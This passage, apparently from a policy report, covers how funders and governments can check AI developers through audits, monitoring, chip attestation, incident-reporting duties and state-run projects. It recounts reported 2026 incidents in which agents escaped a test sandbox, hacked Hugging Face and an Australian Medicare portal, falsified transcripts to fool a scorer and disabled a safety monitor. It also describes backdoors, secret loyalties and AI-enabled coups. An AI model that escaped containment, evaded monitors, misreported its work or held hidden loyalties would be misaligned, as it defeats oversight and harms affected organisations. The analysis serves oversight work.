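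Enforcement may be weak. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but the Treasury requested only seven new staff and less than $10 million. Whether a deal is legal can depend on how much computation a private Chinese company used to train a model, and the American investor usually has to rely on the company's own figure.

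## How outsiders can check a developer and its models

Funders mostly rely on what the developer reports, as when an American investor has to accept a Chinese company's own figure for its computation. An outsider can check some of what developers report, but the access needed depends on what the funder wants to know.

| Check | What it can reveal | Access the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Dangerous abilities and hidden dispositions | Permission to question the model with its safeguards off; for hidden dispositions, usually the weights and training data as well |
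| Auditing the organisation | Weak security, ignored warnings and unreported incidents | The premises, original records, access logs and private interviews with staff |
| Monitoring use | Misuse by people, and a model acting outside its task | A running record of requests and actions, and someone with the power to stop them |

A funder can't infer the results of a security review from the results of model tests, or the reverse, because a laboratory with excellent security can still train a model with a backdoor, and a thief can copy a model that has passed every test.

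### Searching a model for hidden aims

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, distinguishes three kinds of hidden objective. Ideological bias slants a model's answers in general. A backdoor makes the model behave in a particular way when a certain condition occurs. A secret loyalty makes the model promote someone's interests whenever it can, without a trigger. For example, the model might overlook intelligence that would incriminate that person.

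Ordinary testing is poor at finding any of these if the behaviour is rare. If it appears in one request in a million, a tester who sends 100,000 random requests has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need to send about three million for a 95% chance. The tester also has to recognise it, and a slightly slanted summary looks much like an honest mistake. Testers can improve their odds by focusing on situations where a hidden loyalty would matter, but they have to think of those situations first. The ministry in the earlier example tested payroll code and did not think of border control.

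In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a model. Its researchers trained the model to seek high scores from the automated systems that grade answers during training, even where those systems were wrong. Four teams that didn't know this had three days to find out what was odd about the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and it failed. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, most outside auditors have the same level of access as the fourth team.

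Only one team had restricted access, so the result can't show how often such a team would fail. It's still a good reason for a funder to ask for more than the access an ordinary customer has. The successful teams also had help that a real auditor may not get. The people who planted the objective gave them the relevant data, whereas a dishonest developer could leave some of it out. A real auditor also has to decide when to stop looking, because a model may have no hidden objective to find.

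Work from 2026 is only partly encouraging. In one of Anthropic's tests, an audit exposed a model that had been asked to repair a crashing safety monitor and instead disabled its detection. The researchers say the main limitation is their focus on overt sabotage. A model that quietly does slightly worse work than it could would be harder to catch.

Checking the training data has a weakness too. A dishonest developer with a copy of the funder's screening test can keep trying harmful examples until one passes. The funder should therefore keep its screening tests away from the developer.

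Developers can fairly object to giving auditors the weights, because every extra copy is another one that could be stolen. Auditors can instead work on the developer's computers, under the same restrictions on copying as its staff. That protects the weights, but the auditors then depend on the developer to show them the right model.

### Why a government shouldn't be the only tester

The US government has begun to arrange its own tests. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before a wider release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Participation is voluntary, and the National Security Agency sets a classified benchmark that determines which models qualify.

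Government testers know about threats that private testers don't, and they have strong reason to catch a model that favours its developer or a foreign state, but the Foundation for American Innovation argues that they have no such reason to look for one that favours the administration. The agencies able to do the testing all belong to the executive branch, which also licenses chip exports, enforces antitrust law and decides which products its departments may buy, so a developer might slant a model towards the administration's preferences without being asked. Officials could also use their testing access to influence the model themselves.

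The article describes an incentive but doesn't identify a model that any official has biased. Most fears about secret loyalties also rest on incentives rather than known cases. A funder that waited for a proven case might wait a long time, because the only body looking for one would have a reason not to find it.

The foundation proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, either inside the Government Accountability Office or in a new body, and publishes its results where it can. This would help least when one party controls both Congress and the White House. The evaluator would also need specialists and access to classified versions of the models, because the commercial version could pass tests that an agency's version would fail. Several testers who answer to different people would be safer than one, since anyone hiding a bias would have to get it past all of them. Outside researchers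 can start testing the commercial models now.

Secrecy makes the current arrangement harder to trust. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to President Trump asking the government to publish its framework for reviewing models. There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train models to pass them if they were published, but it doesn't apply to the rules on who sees the results and what happens to a model that does badly. The order also lets agencies help choose which partners get a model early, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this against companies in conflict with the administration.

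### When the inspector sides with the developer

The earlier inspection calculations assumed that an inspector who finds a lapse reports it. The economist Jean Tirole (1986) dropped that assumption in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, which adds a supervisor to the usual principal and agent.

In Tirole's model the agent produces x = θ + e, where θ is the agent's productivity (high or low) and e is effort. The principal sees only x, so a highly productive agent can put in little effort and pass the result off as hard work by a less productive one. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of θ and sometimes learns nothing. The supervisor can't forge proof but can hide it. When the proof would cost the agent money, the agent has a reason to pay the supervisor to say there was none. Tirole showed that no contract is better for the principal than one that leaves the agent and supervisor nothing to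 gain from such a deal. That contract has to make reporting the proof at least as profitable for the supervisor as hiding it, which costs the principal more than employing a supervisor nobody could bribe.

Suppose an inspector finds that a developer has left its weights unprotected, and a report would cost the developer $50 million. The developer would pay up to $50 million for silence. If a bribe were worth its full amount to the inspector, the funder would have to offer $50 million for the report. But secret payments are risky and hard to spend. If each dollar is worth only 20 cents to the inspector, a reward of $10 million is enough, and the funder can take it out of the money it withholds from the developer. This complicates the earlier advice about penalties, because a larger penalty makes the developer more careful but also increases the reward needed to keep the inspector honest.

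Auditors rarely need a bribe to go easy on a client, because they want to keep the client's business. If an audit firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work indefinitely, the relationship is worth about $10 million to the firm at a 10% discount rate. The developer can legally end it by hiring another auditor, and both sides know this without discussing it.

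The developer shouldn't choose the auditor, set the fee or be able to end the appointment. The funder could do this instead, but a funder that would rather not know about a lapse can choose a lenient auditor too. An industry-wide pool could avoid both problems if developers paid into it and an independent body assigned the auditors.

There is good evidence for this from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more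 truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so a funder can't tell from it which change mattered most. It is also much easier to remeasure smoke from a chimney than to recheck how a laboratory handles warnings.

Rewarding inspectors for the lapses they find could lead them to exaggerate. The supervisor in Tirole's model can't exaggerate because the evidence can't be forged. An access log comes fairly close to that standard, unlike an opinion that the staff are complacent. A funder could limit rewards to findings that a second inspector can confirm from the records.

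### The White House Accord

Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, promising that their companies would submit to outside audits ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

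The accord gave no dates. The companies and the administration agreed some on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

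The auditors have no deadline, so a board committee that meets in late January, a month after the company hired its auditor, may not have an audit to read.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Unless the companies agree otherwise, each can pick its own auditor and presumably pay it, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The board committee could reduce the harm from this arrangement by hiring the auditor itself, without managers' involvement, but it would have to be more independent than OpenAI's overlapping boards suggest.

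All of these measures are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline would break a public promise but no new rule. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

A funder can make the promises binding on its own developer sooner by copying them into a contract that also entitles the funder to the auditor's full report. A company that has endorsed outside audits at the White House would find it awkward to call the same request unreasonable. Small laboratories and contractors haven't signed any promises, so the funder has to negotiate these terms with them from scratch.

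### Watching a model in use

Someone can misuse a model between an auditor's visits. Whether an outsider could notice depends mostly on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who can see and stop its use | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| On the computers of the developer or a cloud provider (hosted access) | The host | The host's records, if a contract or law opens them |
| On the user's own computers, after delivery of the weights | The user | Whatever the user records and agrees to share |
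| On an isolated classified network | The agency that runs the network | Nothing, without a security clearance and a right to inspect |

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 14 specialists in security, AI and open-source intelligence to study how outsiders might detect an AI system that had escaped human control. It concluded that outsiders can detect less as models move from cloud hosting to local computers. Even with cloud hosting, many of the most useful records are private because cloud providers and the companies selling access hold them. The paper describes its methods as exploratory and untested on real incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than three weeks after the paper appeared.

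Hosted access gives a funder the best chance of seeing misuse, but the host is often the developer, whose conduct the funder is trying to check. A developer that has ignored an alarm has a reason to delete the record of it. The funder can require the host to send a copy of each record to a third party as soon as the system creates it. Users will object, sometimes rightly, that their requests are confidential, so the third party could keep the text encrypted and give the funder only counts and alerts until an investigation justifies opening it.

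Once a developer delivers the weights, the user can switch off the recording. A funder might accept this for a drone that has to work without a connection, but it gains little from having the weights delivered to an office with a reliable connection.

Running a model on an isolated network makes theft and sabotage from outside much harder, but it also stops the developer from seeing what the model is doing. The safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement depend on the company keeping the model on cloud computers that it can monitor, so they wouldn't work if the model moved to a network the company couldn't reach. Someone inside the government would have to monitor the model instead. The network could copy every request to a store that only a cleared inspector controls, and the inspector could publish figures for blocked requests and overrides without revealing any operation.

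### What chips can prove

Hardware could let a funder verify some of a developer's claims. Nvidia sells AI processors that support *attestation*, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. If that statement includes a fingerprint of the weights, a funder can confirm that a computer is running the same version of the model that the testers examined. This would be useful on an isolated network, because an official could carry the signed statement out without revealing what anyone had asked the model.

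Attestation works best against remote attackers. In 2025 security researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used inexpensive equipment to extract signing keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. They also showed that the stolen keys could undermine Nvidia's attestation. A developer that runs its own data centre, which is the party the funder most wants to check, is also the best placed to cheat, because the attack requires physical access to the machine.

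Under some more ambitious proposals, chips would save occasional snapshots of a training run so that an inspector could later confirm what the developer had trained and on what data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested part of this idea on small language models in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Verifying a run across many thousands of chips whose owner doesn't want to cooperate would be much harder, and the method wouldn't reveal chips that the owner had never declared.

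A signature also identifies a model without showing that the model is safe. A model with a secret loyalty would still have a valid signature. For now, a funder can reasonably use attestation to confirm that the deployed version is the one that was tested, but will need people to do the other checks.

### What a funder would have known about the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how these checks might have worked on a real developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

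| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this around then |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about agents in a hacking test | On-call staff, who advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal software server, and shut it down | OpenAI's incident responders |
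| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Nobody at OpenAI, by its account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the incident and told Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its part in the attack | The public |

A funder that relied on public statements would have learned of the problem on 21 July, eight weeks after an internal team first saw signs of it. If the developer had been required to report within 24 hours whenever a model reached a forbidden network, the funder would have learned of it in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. If the developer had been required to report only serious incidents, the funder might have heard nothing even in June, because the staff on call didn't think the alarm was serious enough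 to stop the test.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also reports that the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand at the time how much the agents were communicating with each other. This is the same loss of warnings between levels described earlier, but within one company.

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own alarm on 19 July led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and that the two companies then compared evidence. Either way, Hugging Face had announced the breach before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

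Testing OpenAI's products would not have prevented this, because an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking, and the tests deliberately ran without the safeguards that customers get. An audit of the organisation would have had a better chance of preventing it, since an auditor could have asked what happened after each alarm. The audit might also have found a problem in training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents had learned to probe their surroundings when their tools failed, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

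Monitoring would probably have helped most. OpenAI concluded that its production monitoring system would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but that system wasn't covering these tests. A funder should therefore ask for internal tests to be monitored at least as closely as customer use. The monitoring records also have to be stored where the models can't reach them. Axios reports that on 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's own systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

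### What outside investigators could examine

After the attack, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test was scoring them. Roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents. The agents were mainly trying to fool the automatic scorer and seldom seemed to want to deceive people, but a falsified record still misleads an auditor who reads it.

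OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, including its dates, and could remove any information that wasn't already public. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) lists several questions that the agreement excluded, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got and whether the planned repairs were adequate. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

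METR is unusually frank about this pressure. It says in a footnote that the investigators didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. The investigators depended on the developer's goodwill for future access, much as an audit firm depends on repeat business.

Readers criticised the report more harshly in comments on the copy posted to LessWrong, an online forum. OpenAI had blocked access to the model that did most of the hacking, so the investigators couldn't question it. They had too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to analyse it, although GPT-5.6 had taken a small part in the attack. In one case, its analysis understated how malicious an agent's conduct had been. One commenter refused to call the report independent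 and wanted investigators with the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

That seems too dismissive of what METR found. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited the team back twice when the data proved incomplete. METR also says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the exceptions it marks. A funder can put considerable trust in the report's account of what the agents did in mid-July, but would need other evidence to judge whether OpenAI had been careful enough in May and June.

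### The Medicare breach

The other incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards. It retrieved both public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

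Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

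Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports the delay that attracted the most criticism. OpenAI's records first show that it knew of the breach after about 55 days, and it took another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The company attributed the second gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A 24-hour reporting deadline would have removed four weeks of the delay but not the eight weeks before OpenAI knew of the breach.

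The Australian government hadn't noticed the intrusion either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why its systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Australia was the victim of the Medicare breach, not a funder, but a funder might have fared worse. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models under a new disclosure policy. It left out the Medicare breach, apparently because it puts cases that affect other organisations on what it calls a "Slow Track". A funder that read all six reports that day could have believed it was up to date. It would have learned of the breach only when Albanese announced it about a week later, roughly 14 weeks after the breach happened.

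### What a duty to report should contain

Both incidents suggest terms that a funder could write into a grant, contract or investment agreement.

| Part of the duty | What it would require | What went wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A report of any listed event, such as a model reaching a forbidden network or altering records, even if no harm followed | Staff decided that the June alarm didn't justify stopping the test |
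| Deadline | A first notice within 24 hours of suspicion, with details to follow | OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia what it had found |
| Recipients | The funder and the owner of any affected system, each through a named contact who must confirm receipt | The warning went to a public inbox |
| Search | Prompt, regular review of past runs, including internal tests | The Medicare breach went unnoticed for about eight weeks |
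| Pause | No restart of similar work until someone outside the project agrees | Hacking tests resumed two days after staff shut down the compromised server |
| Evidence | Copies of the original records, stored beyond the reach of the models and the project's staff | Agents falsified parts of some transcripts |
| Investigation | For the worst cases, investigators whom the developer doesn't choose and whose text it can't edit, except to protect specified secrets | OpenAI set the scope of METR's work and could redact the report |

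METR wants something similar for the last of these. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

A broad trigger will produce many reports of little importance, but a small technical team could easily read a short notice for each of the 80 or more losses of control that California alleges. Several minor incidents involving the same system might also reveal a pattern that the developer's staff had missed. If there were thousands of notices, the funder would need to group similar events, and it should choose the groups itself.

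OpenAI understandably wants to establish the facts first, since an early report may be wrong and a public one could tell attackers about an unrepaired flaw. Both problems are manageable if the first notice is confidential and the developer can correct it without penalty. Fast reporting is clearly possible, because when OpenAI's staff found the flaw in the software server in early July, they told the software's maker the next day.

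Lawyers will worry that a prompt report amounts to a confession, and California's lawsuit gives them some reason to. A funder can promise not to penalise a developer for an honest, prompt report, but it can't make that promise on behalf of a state attorney general or the owner of a system that a model has damaged. Legislators could keep the report from being used in court while leaving the developer liable for the harm itself.

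The funder also needs someone ready to act on the notice. Services Australia found OpenAI's email on a Friday afternoon, and on Monday its staff began checking whether the flaw was real.

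## Placing dangerous development under direct government supervision

A government can own the site where the work happens and post its own officials there, which makes it less dependent on the developer to report a breach. The United States has run its nuclear weapons laboratories this way since the 1940s, and some researchers have proposed related arrangements for advanced AI.

### How the nuclear laboratories work

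The federal government owns the land, buildings, equipment and plutonium at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, but a contractor runs the laboratory and employs most of its staff. This arrangement is called *government-owned, contractor-operated*, and all but one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories use it. If the department is unhappy with a contractor, it can hire another, and the plutonium and most of the staff stay at the laboratory. By contrast, a funder that drops a private AI company usually loses both the engineers and the model.

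The department reimburses the contractor's approved costs and pays a fee, part of which usually depends on an annual evaluation. Federal officials work at or near each site, and headquarters sends inspectors. If a nuclear accident harms the public, the government covers the contractor's liability under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. This coverage now exceeds $10 billion and applies even if the contractor was grossly negligent. Since 1988 the department has been able to fine contractors that break its nuclear safety rules.

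Under these terms, the contractor no longer pays the $20 million for security, so it saves nothing by skimping on it. It may still lose money by being careful, for example part of its fee if extra precautions make it miss a production target. Suppose that loss is $2 million, and a contractor caught being careless would lose a fee of $50 million. To deter carelessness, the department then has to inspect only 4% of the time, or 20% if its inspectors find one lapse in five. In the earlier calculation, where the developer paid for its own security and had the same $50 million at stake, the department had to inspect 40% of the time, and no rate was enough if inspectors found only one lapse in five.

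However, the government's promise to cover accidents removes most of the financial threat they would otherwise pose. The system therefore relies heavily on inspectors who look for lapses and officials who are willing to cut the fee.

### Rocky Flats

Those officials failed at Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. The government owned the plant, and the aerospace company Rockwell International ran it from 1975. In June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided it to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten violations of hazardous-waste and clean-water laws and paid a fine of $18.5 million.

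The Department of Energy had staff overseeing the plant throughout. A few months after the raid, GAO reported that the department's award fees to Rockwell did not adequately reflect the plant's environmental, safety and health problems. Rockwell had collected more in bonuses than it later paid in fines. The company argued that the department had known about and approved its practices. That defence was plausible because the department wanted the plant to produce warheads as well as keep the water clean, and warhead production was much easier to measure.

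Taxpayers bore most of the cost. The cleanup lasted until 2005 and cost about $7 billion. When the plant's neighbours settled a lawsuit against its former operators for $375 million in 2016, the government paid because it had indemnified the operators.

Later findings suggest that the oversight failures went beyond Rocky Flats. GAO put the department's contract management on its list of high-risk government programmes in 1990, and parts of it were still on the list in 2025. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. Federal officials at the site told the department's inspector general that they had been instructed to evaluate only whether the contractor accomplished the mission, not how it did so. These officials had access that most funders lack, but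 their department had discouraged them from using it.

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 as an outside check on the Department of Energy. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), the president appoints up to five experts to the board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. The department has to let the board into its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but it can reject them.

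The nuclear record applies only partly to AI. Rocky Flats shows that a state can neglect safety at its own site, but the failure there was pollution, not theft. Plutonium is also easier to guard than a file, because staff can weigh it and detectors can find it at the gate. Model weights are more like bomb designs, which the Soviet Union obtained through spies in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls the physicist Klaus Fuchs perhaps the most important of these spies. Like Williams at Trenchant, Fuchs had authorised access.

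### A single government project for AI

Hastings-Woodhouse considers what would happen if the US government brought all development of artificial general intelligence into one project under its control. The report takes no position on whether the government should do this, but it proposes seven safety features in case it does.

| Feature | What it would require | Loss of control it would most reduce |
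|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Reports at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability; protected ways to dissent | Drift |
| Pause protocols | Power for any member of the technical staff to halt a training run, with senior approval for longer pauses | Drift |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts with legal power to refuse large training runs and some internal uses of a model | Drift |
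| Audit and risk monitoring | One team to look for weaknesses in the safety measures, and another to estimate the chance of catastrophe | Drift and concealment |
| Geopolitics division | Intelligence on rival countries, and plans for crises such as stolen weights or an attempted coup | Diversion, mostly after it happens |
| Verification project | Technology to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI | Drift, if countries agree on limits |
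| Automated research plan | Limits on how much authority AI systems have over AI research and how far they may speed it up | Drift and concealment |

The pause protocol is the most detailed of these. A worried engineer would tell a designated colleague, who would stop the training run. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, the case would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. The board would make the final decision on resuming the run.

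OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue after the alarm in June 2026. If staff had made the same decision about a training run under this protocol, one person who disagreed could have stopped it. A spy could also use the protocol to sabotage the project, a risk Hastings-Woodhouse accepts for the sake of reacting quickly. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage.

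The project would also have to stop at fixed checkpoints: before and after the main training run, before anyone uses the model internally, and each time before the model gets more access or computing power. At each one, the technical team would present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to agree before the project could continue. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A government that had created the project to beat China might be unwilling to pause it.

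One clear advantage of a single project over competing companies is that it can set one threshold for stopping without the risk that a less careful American rival will overtake it.

A state project could also impose security measures that companies avoid. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. That level should stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders, and only the top two address hostile states. Reaching those two could require intrusive vetting, restrictions on foreign travel and work in windowless rooms without personal phones. A company that imposed these measures alone would lose staff to its competitors. A state project could impose them on everyone, which would make diversion less likely, although vetting might not stop someone with Williams's background.

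### An allied partnership

Belfield instead proposes a project in which the United States, allied democracies and leading companies would jointly pay for the most expensive training runs. One model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which a private company led the work and allies received access according to what they contributed. Belfield notes that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

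The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. The U.S. government would probably make the decisions after consulting its allies. The allies' influence would come from what they could withhold, including the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories used to make advanced chips.

Belfield ranks national projects, allied partnerships and private companies on seven qualities. National projects rank first for security, followed by partnerships and then companies. For resistance to misuse by those in charge, partnerships rank first and national projects last. Partnerships rank last for feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements in an unsettled debate.

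The partnership would make drift harder to hide, because several governments and companies would need to know when a training run was due, how long it would last and what data it would use. They could also compare their own tests of the finished model, making concealment harder. The partnership would protect least against diversion, because Belfield suggests licensed organisations in each country might receive copies of the weights. Belfield's alternative, hosted access from a central site, would be safer.

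### Whether the state has the skill, and whether it would race

Governments may not be competent to run such a project. Belfield argues that the US government has had little interest in or experience with large state-run projects for decades, and that buying the leading AI companies would cost trillions of dollars. Hiring a contractor avoids much of this problem, as it did at Los Alamos, but the government still has to judge the contractor's work. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that GAO or the ordinary inspectors general have the expertise to do this, and suggests a special inspector general for the project.

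The government already has some of the skill needed for supervision. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the National Security Agency as the only federal agency with the staff and ability to test the leading models by attacking them. Competent supervision is therefore possible, but it would depend heavily on one of the most secretive parts of the government.

A government might also take more risks than the companies it replaced. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with lightly regulated private development. It rates the danger from malicious or careless users as high under private development and low under a national project. But the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime rise from medium to high under a national project, and the risk of losing control of the AI is high in both cases.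 These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to build the means to halt frontier AI development, and they consider both paths unacceptably dangerous.

Defenders can reply that a project with a comfortable lead need not hurry. Belfield thinks an allied partnership would have such a lead because its members make nearly all the advanced chips. But its leaders would have to know they were ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later believed mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. The report therefore recommends separating the people who assess China's progress from those who build the models, who could exaggerate the threat to justify moving faster. This seems wise, but it would not stop a president who had already decided to race.

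### Dangerous power in few hands

A project could guard its weights perfectly and still be dangerous because of the people in charge of it. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but their leaders needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. The authors identify three ways in which AI could remove that need:

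- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey them alone.
- The head of an AI project could give its models secret loyalties, which later models and military systems would inherit.
- A few people could have sole access to systems that surpass human experts at hacking, strategy and designing weapons.

The three reinforce each other. An executive whose staff are all obedient AI systems could order them to build a secret loyalty into the next model, and no human employee would be there to report it. Such a staff would also remove the check that comes from people refusing orders. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, another article from Forethought, cites South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders and probably prevented something worse.

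No one has yet staged a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on AI far more capable than anything available when the paper was written in April 2025. Keeping the state out would not remove the danger, because the argument also applies to private companies, whose chief executives are, according to the paper, the most likely source of secret loyalties.

But they argue that a single project would make it considerably worse. Outsiders would know much less than the project about how to create or detect a secret loyalty, so they couldn't audit its models properly. The project couldn't reliably audit itself either, because the AI systems it used for the audit might share the loyalty. With no competitors, it would have less reason to let anyone else use its best models. And the armed forces would depend on one supplier, so a hidden flaw in its models could be in every system they used.

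The authors therefore want governments to use several independent suppliers, especially for military AI. The underlying models must be independent too, because buying drones from four manufacturers isn't enough if all four designed them with the same company's AI. Different suppliers' systems could then monitor each other, and if one supplier's systems were loyal to a particular person or group, that loyalty would not give them control of the whole force.

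Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that a single project could improve security, spend more on safety and reduce racing, but they advise against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government centralises anyway, they want courts, legislators and ideally allies to oversee the project, and rules that prevent any one official from controlling it. Forethought's article on government use adds outside audits and an expiry date to these safeguards, and recommends drafting the plan now. A government would probably create such a project during a crisis, when officials tend to adopt whatever plan already exists.

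### Fewer sites or more suppliers

Using several suppliers means guarding more sites, and a thief needs to get into only one. But it also makes a secret loyalty harder to hide if the suppliers' systems really do check each other, because the loyalty would have to escape notice at all of them.

Suppose each supplier independently has a 2% chance of losing its model's weights in a given year and a 5% chance that its model contains a secret loyalty its own tests miss. Using four suppliers instead of one raises the chance of at least one loss from 2% to about 8%, but it lowers the chance that every model is compromised from 5% to about one in 160,000.

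The second result is much too optimistic because it assumes the suppliers are independent. They may buy training data from the same firms, hire each other's engineers and face pressure from the same president. If a common cause accounts for half of the 5%, the chance that all four are compromised is at least 2.5%, and adding more suppliers can't reduce it below that. Suppliers also can't check each other well if one is far ahead. So two or three separate suppliers would probably be better than ten that share data and tools.

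The right number of developers depends on the capability. A single guarded site with inspectors from several institutions is better for a model that designs biological weapons, because such a model does the most damage if it gets out. For a model that commands drones or advises generals, the greater danger is that one person secretly controls it, so several suppliers are better.

A government can also combine shared security with separate development. It could own one heavily guarded data centre where several developers train models, each with its own staff, training data and keys to its weights. Whoever ran the data centre could interfere with every model in it, so no single developer or agency should run it alone.

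The US nuclear program shows that a state can own its weapons development sites without relying on one group of experts. In 1952 the government set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and the two now review each other's assessments of the warheads. However, both depend on the same department for money, which limits their independence.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also suggest allowing several companies to sell access to a single project's model. This would achieve less. It would stop a few officials from keeping the model to themselves, but any hidden flaw in the model would still reach every customer.

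### A dangerous discovery the state did not commission

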